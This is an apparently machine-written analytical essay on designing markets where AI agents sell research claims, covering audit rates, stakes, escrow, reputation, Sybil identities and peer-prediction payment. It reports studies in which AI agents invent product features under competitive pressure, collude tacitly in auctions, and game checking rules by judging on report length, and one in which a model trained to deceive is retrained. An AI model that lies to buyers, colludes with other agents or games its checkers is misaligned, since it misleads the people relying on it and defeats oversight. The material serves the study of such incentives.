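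*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the seller's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random submissions then reveal almost nothing about the hidden data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses the reusable holdout, a method that compares the seller's result on its own training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the method returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added, and the buyer has to replace the hidden data after a limited number of these noisy answers.

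A participant who holds many accounts weakens both the Ladder and the reusable holdout. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data that is enough to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. With the reusable holdout, the buyer could set one limit shared by all accounts, but a single operator could then use it up for everyone.

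In practice, hidden tests have lost reliability more slowly than this suggests. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data and decides the final ranking on another. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign that entrants had fitted their work to the first part. Even among the best submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one of the exceptions, the first part had only 90 examples.

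These contests were easier to protect than a market would be. Entrants gained little from exploiting the visible score, because it did not decide the winner. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) reports that one contestant tried anyway, using a program that resubmitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the contest allowed. The contestant finished first on the visible ranking and seventh on the final one.

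A buyer could base payment on a second hidden set and score each account on it only once. An operator with 1,000 accounts would still get 1,000 tries, but a larger test would make them less useful. If every entry had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best score would be about 92% on a test with 100 examples and 81% on one with 10,000. Large hidden sets are practical for images or text, but 10,000 mould trials would cost far more than the claim is worth.

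## How much checking is needed, and what should sellers stake?

A buyer who cannot test every claim can test a random sample and ask each seller for a stake, which the seller loses if its claim fails a test. A larger stake lets the buyer test fewer claims.

### The audit condition

Suppose a seller knows that its claim is false. It gains V if nobody finds out. If a check exposes the lie, which happens with probability p, the seller receives no payment and loses its stake L. On average, the lie earns

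(1 − p) × V − p × L.

Suppose a seller gains V from a lie that goes undetected and loses L if the buyer exposes it, which happens with probability p. The seller expects no profit from lying if p × (V + L) is at least V, so the buyer has to expose at least V / (V + L) of all lies.

A seller that charges $1,000 for a claim and stakes nothing has nothing to lose by lying, so the buyer would have to expose every lie to deter it. With a $4,000 stake, exposing one lie in five is enough. These figures assume that the buyer holds the $1,000 until any check is over. If the seller has already spent the money, it can lose only the stake, so the buyer has to expose one lie in four.

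Replications also miss some lies. If a replication catches a lie 80% of the time, the buyer has to test 25% of all claims (the audit rate) to expose 20% of the lies. The buyer must draw the claims at random after sellers have submitted them, because a seller that could predict the draw would lie only about the other claims.

Making lies merely less profitable than honest work is not enough, because an agent can produce them by the thousand.

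*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that report to each other, and adds the cost of producing a report. The buyer needs more checks if a misleading report costs less to produce than an honest one, but the printed formula implies fewer because the sign of the cost term is reversed.

They also ran an experiment in which one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them, with audits of 30% of proposals. When the proposer gained 2 points from a bad trade and lost 1 if exposed, the condition failed by a wide margin, because 0.3 × (2 + 1) is 0.9, which is less than 2. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules, and the rate was below 1% even without audits. So few bad trades were approved under any terms that the experiment provides little evidence about deterrence.

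### What audits cost honest sellers

True findings can fail a replication too. If 20% of them do and 25% of claims are audited, honest sellers lose their $4,000 stake on 5% of their claims, an average cost of $200 per claim. They also lose the $1,000 price on those claims, which adds $50. The table shows other stakes that are just large enough to deter a $1,000 lie if each replication costs $4,000.

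| Stake | Share of lies to expose | Audit rate | Replication cost per claim sold | Honest claims that lose their stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 80% | 100% | $4,000 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 62.5% | $2,500 | 12.5% |
| $4,000 | 20% | 25% | $1,000 | 5% |
| $9,000 | 10% | 12.5% | $500 | 2.5% |
| $39,000 | 2.5% | 3.1% | $125 | 0.6% |

Honest sellers lose an average of $250 per claim in every row. This is the price times the share of true claims that fail the check (20%), divided by the share of lies that fail it (80%). A larger stake makes losses rarer but proportionally bigger, so only a more accurate check can reduce the average.

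The buyer's own costs fall as the stake rises. Becker (1968) argued similarly in *Crime and Punishment* that higher fines can replace some policing, because catching offenders uses up resources while a fine only moves money. But in a research market, few sellers can deposit $39,000 for a $1,000 sale, and cautious ones may refuse to.

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) examines which reports are worth checking. In its model, an investor can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an inspection. If inspections cannot be random, the best contract resembles a loan, and the investor inspects only when the borrower says it cannot pay. A buyer of research can likewise skip checking reports that earn the seller nothing, such as an unpaid admission that an experiment failed.

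*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) found that audits should be random and that people found to be honest should receive a reward. In the example, the buyer could pay $1,333 to each seller whose claim passes an audit and raise the stake to $4,333. The bonus would fully cover honest sellers' average losses, and lying would still earn nothing on average.

Some buyers cannot fine anyone. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) examines how to award a single prize, such as a week in a robotic laboratory, when every applicant wants it and may exaggerate the value of giving it to them. Under the best rule, the giver names a favourite and a threshold in advance. If no other applicant's stated value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise the giver checks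 the applicant with the highest net value, who wins if the statement was true.

### Second chances and graded penalties

An operator can protect honest sellers by running a second replication whenever the first one fails and taking the stake only if both fail. If the replications' errors are independent, 4% of audited true claims lose their stake instead of 20%, but only 64% of audited lies are exposed instead of 80%. Raising the stake from $4,000 to $5,250 keeps the deterrent as strong at the same audit rate. Honest sellers' average loss then falls from $250 to $62.50, while the second replications cost $200 per honest claim. With a stake large enough for a 3% audit rate, the second replications would cost only about $25 per honest claim and save honest sellers just as much. The saving is smaller if both replications fail for the same reason, such as a missing step in the seller's instructions.

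Another option is to let sellers appeal at their own risk. Suppose a seller whose claim failed can pay $4,000 for a second replication. If the claim passes, the seller recovers that fee plus its stake and the price, which together total $5,000. A seller with a true claim has an 80% chance of recovering the $5,000 and a 20% chance of losing the fee, so it gains $3,200 on average by appealing. A seller with a false claim would lose $2,200 on average, so it will not appeal.

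Penalties can also depend on a seller's whole record. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, design such a penalty for online shops run by AI agents, where the platform sees complaints but never learns which product descriptions were true. If r is a seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and D is its complaint rate, each round lowers its reputation by

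c × (1 + λ × r) × (D − τ),

or by nothing if D is below the tolerance τ. The constants c and λ set how severe the penalty is and how much it grows with reputation. The platform sets τ slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, which it estimates from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This estimate works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

A research market could tolerate a failure rate of up to 30%. An honest seller with 100 audited claims, each with a 20% chance of failing, would exceed that limit less than 1% of the time. But a dishonest seller could make one claim in six false before its expected failure rate reached 30%.

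The penalty also has to affect what the agent does. In simulations by Yang, Wang and colleagues, agents under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. They lied much less when lying reduced their sales and a note after each fall in their score reminded them to watch their reputation and revenue. They did not correct themselves in the same way when the prompt only stated the reputation rule. The owner of a research agent sees the lost income and can connect it to the agent's behavior.

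### Sellers with little capital

At $4,000 per claim, a seller with 100 claims awaiting a decision would have $400,000 tied up in stakes. Tomašev and colleagues see this problem in their plan for a registry of failed experiments. An institution that wants to charge for its failed results must deposit a stake proportional to the fee, and loses it if an audit finds the data false or mass-produced for profit. They warn that requiring a stake favours wealthy institutions, which can leave money in escrow for longer and spread their risk over more projects.

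The buyer could accept a smaller stake and audit more often, but only if checks are cheap. With a $1,000 stake, replications would cost an average of $2,500 per $1,000 claim. If each check cost $20, the average would fall to $12.50, so a small seller of software or proofs could operate with almost no capital. A small seller in laboratory science would need a university or an insurer to guarantee its stake, or would have to build up the stake from earlier sales.

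### Replication escrow and bounties

Tomašev and colleagues propose an escrow funded from the seller's earnings. Once the claim about compound K earns royalties, a smart contract locks up part of them. The market then offers an independent laboratory a bounty for trying to reproduce the result. Auditing agents can specialise in this work, designing protocols to replicate or disprove the finding.

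A cryptographic lottery picks the auditors, so auditors and sellers cannot choose each other. The auditors do not learn who made the claim or what other auditors are finding. Each submits a sealed verdict and reveals it later, which stops auditors from copying one another.

If the laboratory reproduces the effect, the contract releases the escrow to the seller. If it does not, the market corrects its records and automatically notifies everyone whose work relied on the claim. An auditor or seller caught colluding loses its reputation, its permissions and its institution's stake.

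Escrow reduces the capital a seller needs, but it does not replace the stake. Suppose half of the $1,000 price goes into escrow and a laboratory replicates every claim. A liar keeps $500 and has a 20% chance of collecting the other half, so it earns $600 on average. With the whole price in escrow, it still earns $200 on average, and removing that profit would take a further stake of $250. Tomašev and colleagues do not set the share that goes into escrow or say who receives the money after a failed replication. The laboratory's bounty should not depend on its findings, because a laboratory paid only for confirming claims would have a reason to confirm them.

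### Why checkers stop looking

A checker can collect its fee without checking anything, and it runs little risk if almost every claim is true. *Operator*, a company white paper (Shi and Joo, 2025), proposes a system that relies on outsiders to look for errors. An agent posts a stake with its finished work. Anyone can challenge the work, and a verifier decides who is right. If the challenger wins, the agent loses its stake and the challenger earns a reward. Others can challenge the verifier's ruling, and a verifier that ruled wrongly loses its own stake.

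In the model, a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the stake exceeds the cost of the check. With a $4,000 stake and a $400 check, challenging is worthwhile only if more than 10% of claims are false. If fewer are false, challengers stop, lying becomes profitable again, and false claims increase until challengers return. The market therefore settles at around 10% false claims. If a check costs $4,000, as a laboratory replication does in the example, a challenger would have to be certain of an error just to break even.

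Shi and Joo conclude that truth is "the only rational outcome" when challenges are profitable. This does not follow, because challenges are profitable only if some claims are false. A profitable challenge also does not guarantee that the agent's expected loss exceeds what it gains from cheating. Shi and Joo acknowledge that challengers may ignore work that seems unlikely to contain errors, and suggest paying some of them to investigate regardless of expected profit.

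Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find a similar pattern among workers who hand tasks to an AI and decide how carefully to check its output. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, but checking takes the same effort whether or not there is an error to find. For a worker of medium skill, the formulas from their worked example give a best checking effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.68 when the AI is wrong 35% of the time and 0.13 when it is wrong 10% of the time. Below an error rate of about 6%, the worker does best not to check at all. They also show that a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from careful checking to none.

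The operator can keep checkers alert by planting claims it knows are false. Suppose 5% of the claims sent to a checker are plants, a proper check costs $400 and catches 80% of them, and a checker who does no work approves everything. A $10,000 penalty for each missed plant is then just enough to make checking worthwhile, because checking reduces expected penalties by 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 per claim. A diligent checker would still lose an average of $100 per claim for the plants it missed, so its fee has to cover that as well as the $400 cost of checking.

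The plants must look like ordinary claims, or checkers will examine only the suspicious ones. The operator also has to include claims it knows to be true, since a checker could catch every plant by rejecting everything. Planting claims costs little in software. In a laboratory, each plant uses up a $4,000 replication from which the buyer learns nothing new, which adds about $200 per claim if 5% of claims are plants. Plants do not solve the problem of overloaded checkers, and they make the queue slightly longer.

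### Collusion between seller and checker

A seller with a false claim and a $4,000 stake faces an 80% chance of losing $5,000 in an audit, so it would pay a checker up to $4,000 for a favourable verdict. With a $39,000 stake, it would pay up to $32,000. Combining large stakes with rare audits reduces the number of replications, but it also gives sellers with false claims more reason to bribe each checker.

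Assigning checkers at random makes it harder for a seller to find one who will take a bribe. If five of 50 laboratories take bribes, a random draw picks one of them 10% of the time, and a draw of two picks a corrupt pair less than 1% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues expect random assignment, blinding and the seizure of stakes to make collusion "highly unlikely", but they give no figures. Blinding is weak if the seller can contact every laboratory and describe its claim. Random assignment also fails if the seller can register laboratories, since 50 fake ones added to 50 real ones would be picked half the time. AI agents may also collude without an explicit agreement. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found tacit collusion among agents that met repeatedly in an auction.

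Market designers also have to decide where a lost stake goes. Paying it to the challenger, as in Operator, rewards people for inventing errors as well as finding them. The design in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) destroys lost stakes instead, so that nobody profits from another's loss and partners cannot pass reputation to each other by losing on purpose. Challengers then earn nothing from a seller's stake, so someone else has to pay for the checks.

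### Reputation as a stake

A seller with regular customers can lose future profit even if it has deposited nothing. Suppose being caught lying would cost it $15,000 in future profit as well as its $4,000 stake. For a $1,000 claim, the buyer then has to expose only 5% of lies to make lying unprofitable.

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models agents that buy answers from AI models and resell them. Customers cannot see whether an agent paid to verify an answer, but they leave for good after the first false one. An agent therefore verifies only if the cost is no more than the reduction in the chance of an error multiplied by the discounted value of the customer's future business. An agent that places no value on future business never verifies. If verification costs $300 and lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 5%, the customer's future business must be worth at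 least $2,000 for the agent to verify.

Future business gives an agent a reason to verify its answers only if the price exceeds its costs. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, the agent pays 0.05 for an answer and 0.125 for enough verification to halve a 20% error rate. By their formula, an agent that values the next period's income at 95% of today's will keep verifying only if the price is at least about 0.36, roughly twice its costs. At 75%, the price has to be at least about 0.71. If customers pick the cheapest seller regardless of quality, agents lose this reason to verify. Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that agents verify more in markets where more customers have a lot to lose from errors, such as law and medicine.

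Some sellers' customers notice a false answer at once, whereas a false research finding may survive for years. At a 10% interest rate, a loss five years away counts for only 62% of its size today. Evidence from AI agents is modest so far. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that one-off trade with expert agents largely broke down when the experts were not liable for their work, and that private reputation had small positive effects.

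Reputation protects small purchases better than large ones. If the seller with $15,000 of future profit offers a $50,000 claim, the buyer has to expose 72% of lies. A fraudster could build a good record by selling cheap, true claims, then use it to sell one expensive lie. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that audit rates could fall towards zero for agents with good records, which would make this fraud easier. Yang, Wang and colleagues instead penalise sellers with better reputations more heavily, because customers scrutinise them less. With their settings, the most trusted seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as the least trusted one for the same excess of complaints. The platform cannot measure how much scrutiny declines, so it has to assume a figure.

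### Cheap identities and the MagMell design

All of this assumes that a seller cannot start again under a new name. If an established account is worth $15,000 in future profit and a new one is free and worth $14,000, exposure costs the owner only $1,000. An owner can also run many Sybil identities at once and have them praise one another. According to Prost, Douceur showed that no network can prevent an owner from running many identities without a central authority that vouches for them, except under unrealistic assumptions. Friedman and Resnick, whom Prost also cites, found that where new names are easy to get, people have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

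Prost's MagMell, published in November 2026, is a design for a network where scientists publish papers and assess each other's work. Joining under a new identity requires effort and trust instead of an entry fee, because a fee would exclude poorer researchers. Usually, an existing member vouches for the newcomer and stakes some of their own reputation for a year, losing it if the newcomer proves to be a fake or a colluder. Each member can vouch for only five people a year. Newcomers spend half a year on probation, during which they face limits on what they can stake and can't vouch for others. Institutions can also vouch for newcomers, and outsiders can earn entry through recognition from at least two research communities.

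MagMell then ranks each author by the weakest of several signals. One measures recognition by others, and the rest are meant to detect manipulation, such as endorsers whom nobody trusts or authors who trade citations. An attack that raises one signal should lower another. For example, fake accounts can add recognition, but they also lower the average trust in an author's endorsers.

In simulations with invented data, 400 endorsements from fake accounts raised a newcomer's rank by 42 percentage points when the system averaged the signals, and lowered it by 62 when it used the weakest one. A small attack with five machine-written papers still raised authors' ranks by one to three points. The weakest-signal rule also ranked honest authors less accurately, with a correlation to their true quality of 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the average. Under a third rule, the geometric mean, every simulated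 attack lowered the attacker's rank and the correlation was 0.57, so it remains unclear whether the weakest signal is the best choice.

This protection also burdens honest people. The system sent about 5% of honest accounts to a human examiner, and in a more varied population it sent 9.5% of those with unusual but legitimate habits. New accounts started at about the 27th percentile, so 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher by starting again. A lower starting rank would tempt fewer people to do so but would hold back every honest newcomer. Prost has not built the system or tested it on real users, so it is unknown whether vouching and probation are burdensome enough to stop people from starting again.

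Members stake reputation on their assessments of papers, and the system settles each assessment by how independent readers later receive the paper. Its greatest weakness is that criticisms often go unsettled, as 98% of honest ones did in the simulation. When settlement was due, a criticised paper had an average of 1.4 independent readers, compared with 79 for an endorsed one, mostly because few people read poor papers. Prost suggests settling criticisms with replication reports, or with panels of randomly chosen members when the stake is large enough to justify their work, but has tested neither.

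## Can results that nobody can check be paid for honestly?

Some claims would never be settled however many people read them, unlike the unsettled criticisms in Prost's simulation. A seller might explain why an epidemic ended or estimate how a tax affected employment, and nobody can rerun either event. The buyer can still ask several checkers to read the seller's data and logs and say whether the claim is sound or flawed. But the buyer will never learn which checkers were right, so it can only base their pay on how their verdicts compare. Economists call such payment rules peer prediction.

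### Paying for agreement

Suppose the buyer pays two checkers $100 each whenever their verdicts on a claim match. Seventy percent of the claims are sound, and a checker who does the work reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If both do the work and make their mistakes independently, both say "sound" on 46% of claims, both say "flawed" on 22%, and they disagree on 32%. Each earns $68 per claim on average.

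A checker who skips the work and always says "sound" still matches a diligent partner 62% of the time, and doing the work adds only $6 to its average pay. If both checkers always say "sound", each earns $100 for doing nothing, and one who found and reported a flaw would lose that $100. Both saying "sound" is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither checker gains by changing its behaviour alone. Both working honestly is also an equilibrium if the work costs each checker less than $6, but they earn less that way.

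When flaws are rare, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If 90% of claims are sound, a checker who finds a flaw can expect an honest partner to agree only 38% of the time, so it earns more by not reporting the flaw.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the reward for agreeing without checking by also comparing verdicts on different claims. Two checkers both review claim A, and one also reviews claim B while the other reviews claim C. Each earns $100 if their verdicts on A match, and loses $100 if the verdict on B matches the verdict on C. Neither knows which of its claims the other has reviewed.

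| What the two checkers do | Matches on the same claim | Matches on different claims | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work and report honestly | 68% | 52.9% | $15.12 |
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both say "sound" at random, 62% of the time | 52.9% | 52.9% | $0 |
| One works, the other always says "sound" | 62% | 62% | $0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work is an equilibrium under this rule if the payments are large enough to cover its cost, and that no other equilibrium pays more. If a review costs a checker $60, a match has to be worth about $400. Honest work earns less as flaws become rarer. If 95% of claims are sound, it earns only $3.42 for every $100 a match is worth, so a match would have to be worth about $1,750.

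The rule needs to change when checkers can give more than two verdicts. If they grade claims from one to five, a checker who would give a one expects its partner to give a one or a two, and both earn more if they report a one whenever they would give either grade. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work. The condition that rules out merging grades in this way held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

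Their own rule counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than by chance, so a one and a two would match. Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and a checker who ignores the evidence earns nothing on average. The rule works with as few as two checkers and three claims if the buyer knows which grades tend to occur together. Otherwise, the buyer has to estimate that from many reviews.

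### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Comparing different claims requires a supply of similar ones. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works on a single question but needs many respondents. Each checker gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the checkers will give each verdict. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score, which has two parts. The first is

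ln(actual share giving the checker's verdict / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. It is positive when a verdict is more common than the group predicted. The second part is a penalty that grows as the checker's own prediction gets further from the actual shares.

Suppose 90% of claims are sound and the rest have a subtle flaw that only 40% of checkers find. When a claim is sound, 5% of checkers mistakenly report a flaw. A checker who finds no flaw expects about 7% of the others to report one. A checker who finds a flaw expects 21%, because finding it is evidence that the claim is bad. If the claim is flawed, 40% of checkers report it, compared with an average prediction of 11%. At $100 per point, the first part of the score then pays $127 to each checker who answered "flawed" and takes $37 from each who answered "sound", although most answered "sound". If the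 claim is sound, checkers who answered "flawed" lose $43 and those who answered "sound" earn $3.

A majority vote would have accepted the flawed claim. The serum pays the minority who saw the flaw because even those who missed it know that such flaws are rare. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the checkers' scores sum to zero, so the buyer has to add a fee to attract them.

Prelec's guarantee holds only for very large groups. Later versions work for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that one of them pays the most when everybody gives the same answer.

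### Letting a later forecast settle earlier ones

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the missing outcome with a later, better-informed forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability that the claim is true. After each forecast the market closes with a small, fixed probability. The final forecast then settles the earlier ones. If a forecaster changed the probability from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, it earns

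r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

At $100 per point, a forecaster who raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns $25 if the final forecast is 0.9 and loses $34 if it is 0.2. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so nobody earns anything if everyone copies.

Forecasters near the end have a reason to exaggerate, because later forecasters will treat the exaggeration as evidence and move towards it, so the last few receive a flat fee. For everyone else, enough new evidence arrives afterwards to outweigh the effect of a false report. If each forecaster has one piece of yes-or-no evidence that is right 80% of the time, a formula in the paper requires six later forecasters. If the smallest difference between two pieces of evidence were a tenth as large, the formula would require about 26.

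Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium but leave experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical because nothing outside such a market constrains its price. It describes a market on replications whose organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their accuracy is little evidence of how they would have behaved had they known. Srinivasan and colleagues' model also lets each forecaster take part only once. An owner with several accounts could forecast early and use later accounts to push the final forecast in the same direction.

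### When checkers share more than the truth

These guarantees require checkers to start from the same general beliefs and to care only about their payment, which excludes anyone the seller employs. Most importantly, whether a claim is sound or unsound, one checker's mistake about it must not make another's more likely. Two copies of one AI model break this condition even if they never communicate. The table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to four pairs of checkers, again with 70% of claims sound.

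| Pair of checkers | Matches on the same claim | Matches on different claims | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent checkers, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 52.9% | $15.12 |
| A perfect checker and one right 80% of the time | 80% | 54.8% | $25.20 |
| Two copies of one model that is right 80% of the time | 100% | 52.9% | $47.12 |
| Two checkers who say "sound" if the report is longer than average | 100% | 50% | $50.00 |

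When two checkers use copies of the same model and both miss the same flaw, they collect the full $100 for matching, just as they do when both are right. A checker whose partner uses a popular model therefore earns $47.12 by renting the same model, but only $25.20 by finding out the truth.

The last pair earns the most, despite looking only at the report's length. The figures assume that half of the reports are long and that length is unrelated to soundness. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is general. If checkers can easily observe some irrelevant feature, no payment rule based only on their verdicts can guarantee that honesty pays best, unless the buyer already knows how honest verdicts would be distributed. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that their rule resists it only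 if honest verdicts are more strongly correlated than verdicts based on the irrelevant feature.

Copies also distort a self-resolving market. If ten copies misread the same table, and each treats every earlier forecast as independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, together they would move the forecast from 50% to 99.9999%. An honest forecaster who had lowered the forecast early would lose money.

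### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models are not copies, but their errors are far from independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

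Two checkers with error rates of 20% will both accept 4% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 20% if the checkers are copies of each other. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written verdicts. With that correlation, the two checkers would both accept 8% of false claims. Under the agreement rule they would earn $23.12, of which $8 comes from the correlation between their errors. A seller that receives $1,000 whenever both checkers answer "sound" would expect $80 from a false claim picked at random, and more if it looked for flaws that the models tend to miss.

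Buying the two verdicts from different developers doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the models. Adding more models also has limited value. In a study that Gorbett and colleagues cite, nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

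Other tests looked at whether models choose the same wrong answer:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), almost every pair of models did so more often than chance would predict. The effect was stronger for more accurate models, so it may not fade as models improve.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
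- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. Its sample of 46 science questions is too small to establish how common this is.

A buyer can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "compound K slows the mould" and "compound K does not slow the mould". If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

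### Experiments with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models. A third model, called the expert, predicts model A's answer before and after seeing model B's. If seeing B's answer raises the probability the expert gives to A's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, B scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or about 0.92. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to use one answer to improve its prediction of another.

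Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they asked a small model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

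This is promising for a buyer who has only weak checkers of its own. However, the training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, so its results are better evidence about deception than about mistakes that all four share. The theory also assumes that the models have the same prior beliefs, or that the buyer can draw on a large and varied pool of models.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to users who push a wrong answer. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, each with a prediction of how the group would answer, and rewarded each response by its score under the serum. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training did not use the correct answers, but it worked about as well as two methods that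 did, though it required much more computing.

All the "respondents" were samples from one model, so the score targets that model's own belief, as Mytsyk and colleagues note. Such training could make a checker report a flaw it has noticed even when the seller pressures it not to, but it would not help the checker notice a flaw that the model always misses.

Peer prediction has a longer history with human reviewers. In *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) scored reviewers by comparing each pair's reviews, and found that this produced more accurate reviews than offering no incentive. They assumed that reviewers could not influence one another. Lu and others (2024), cited by Qiu and colleagues, use language models to apply peer prediction to written reviews. The evidence from human experiments is mixed. Gao and colleagues list several in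 which people reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Adding a few true checks

If the buyer can replicate some claims of the same kind, it can score checkers against the results. Suppose a review costs a checker $60, a match is worth $2,400, and replications never err. After the verdicts are in, the buyer replicates a random share of the claims and compares each checker's verdict with the replication, again subtracting matches between different claims. Honest work then earns about $605 per replicated claim. For the other claims, the buyer could pay a flat fee or keep comparing checkers with each other.

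With the flat fee, replicating 10% of claims is enough to make honest work worthwhile, whatever other checkers do. If checkers are instead paid by comparing their verdicts, the buyer has to replicate 62%, because two checkers who judge by length would earn $1,200 on each claim that the buyer does not replicate, while two honest ones would earn $363. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for all the peer-prediction rules they considered that can be combined with true checks. They also tried the simpler flat-fee scheme for three years in a large university course, where teaching assistants did the checks, and report that it worked well.

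Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, consider random checks too wasteful. They prove that if each claim has even a tiny chance of getting a trustworthy checker, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium. In their model, though, a checker who skips the work can only guess. An AI checker that skips the work can still see a report's length, format and style, so Gao and colleagues' model fits this market better.

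If a replication costs $4,000, checking 10% of claims adds an average of $400 to the cost of each claim. Checking 1% and paying ten times as much when a replication matches the claim would cut the added cost to $40, but payments would become more erratic.

Checking 10% of claims against the truth restores the models' incentive to do the work and removes the reward for making the same mistake as another model. The buyer also learns which models tend to fail together. But the checks do not correct the verdicts on the other 90% of claims, where two honest models will still sometimes accept the same false result.

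No true check exists for claims about the end of an epidemic or the effect of a tax. The buyer could plant questions whose answers it already knows, such as questions about simulated data with a built-in effect, and base checkers' pay only on their answers to those. These questions, like planted false claims, work only if checkers cannot tell them from real ones.

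## How can a buyer judge a result before paying for it?

A buyer has to decide whether a claim is worth buying before it considers whether the claim is true. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer has a reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

The paradox matters less for long results than for short ones. A seller with 10,000 measurements of mould growth can show a buyer 50 of them, and a buyer who likes the sample still has to pay for the rest. Suppose the seller has also tested another compound, J, and found that it does not work. A laboratory about to spend $4,000 on the same trial would pay $1,000 to know this. The whole result is "compound J fails", so the seller cannot show a sample without revealing all of it. Tomašev and colleagues give the similar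 example of a molecule that failed as a catalyst, where any agent that reads the advertisement gets the result for free.

If sellers hide their results instead, adverse selection drives out those with the best information, as *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains. The usual legal remedy is a non-disclosure agreement, but the seller then has to monitor the buyer and sue if it breaks the agreement. Enforcement is nearly hopeless for compound J, because a laboratory would misuse the result simply by not running a trial.

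### Buyers that forget

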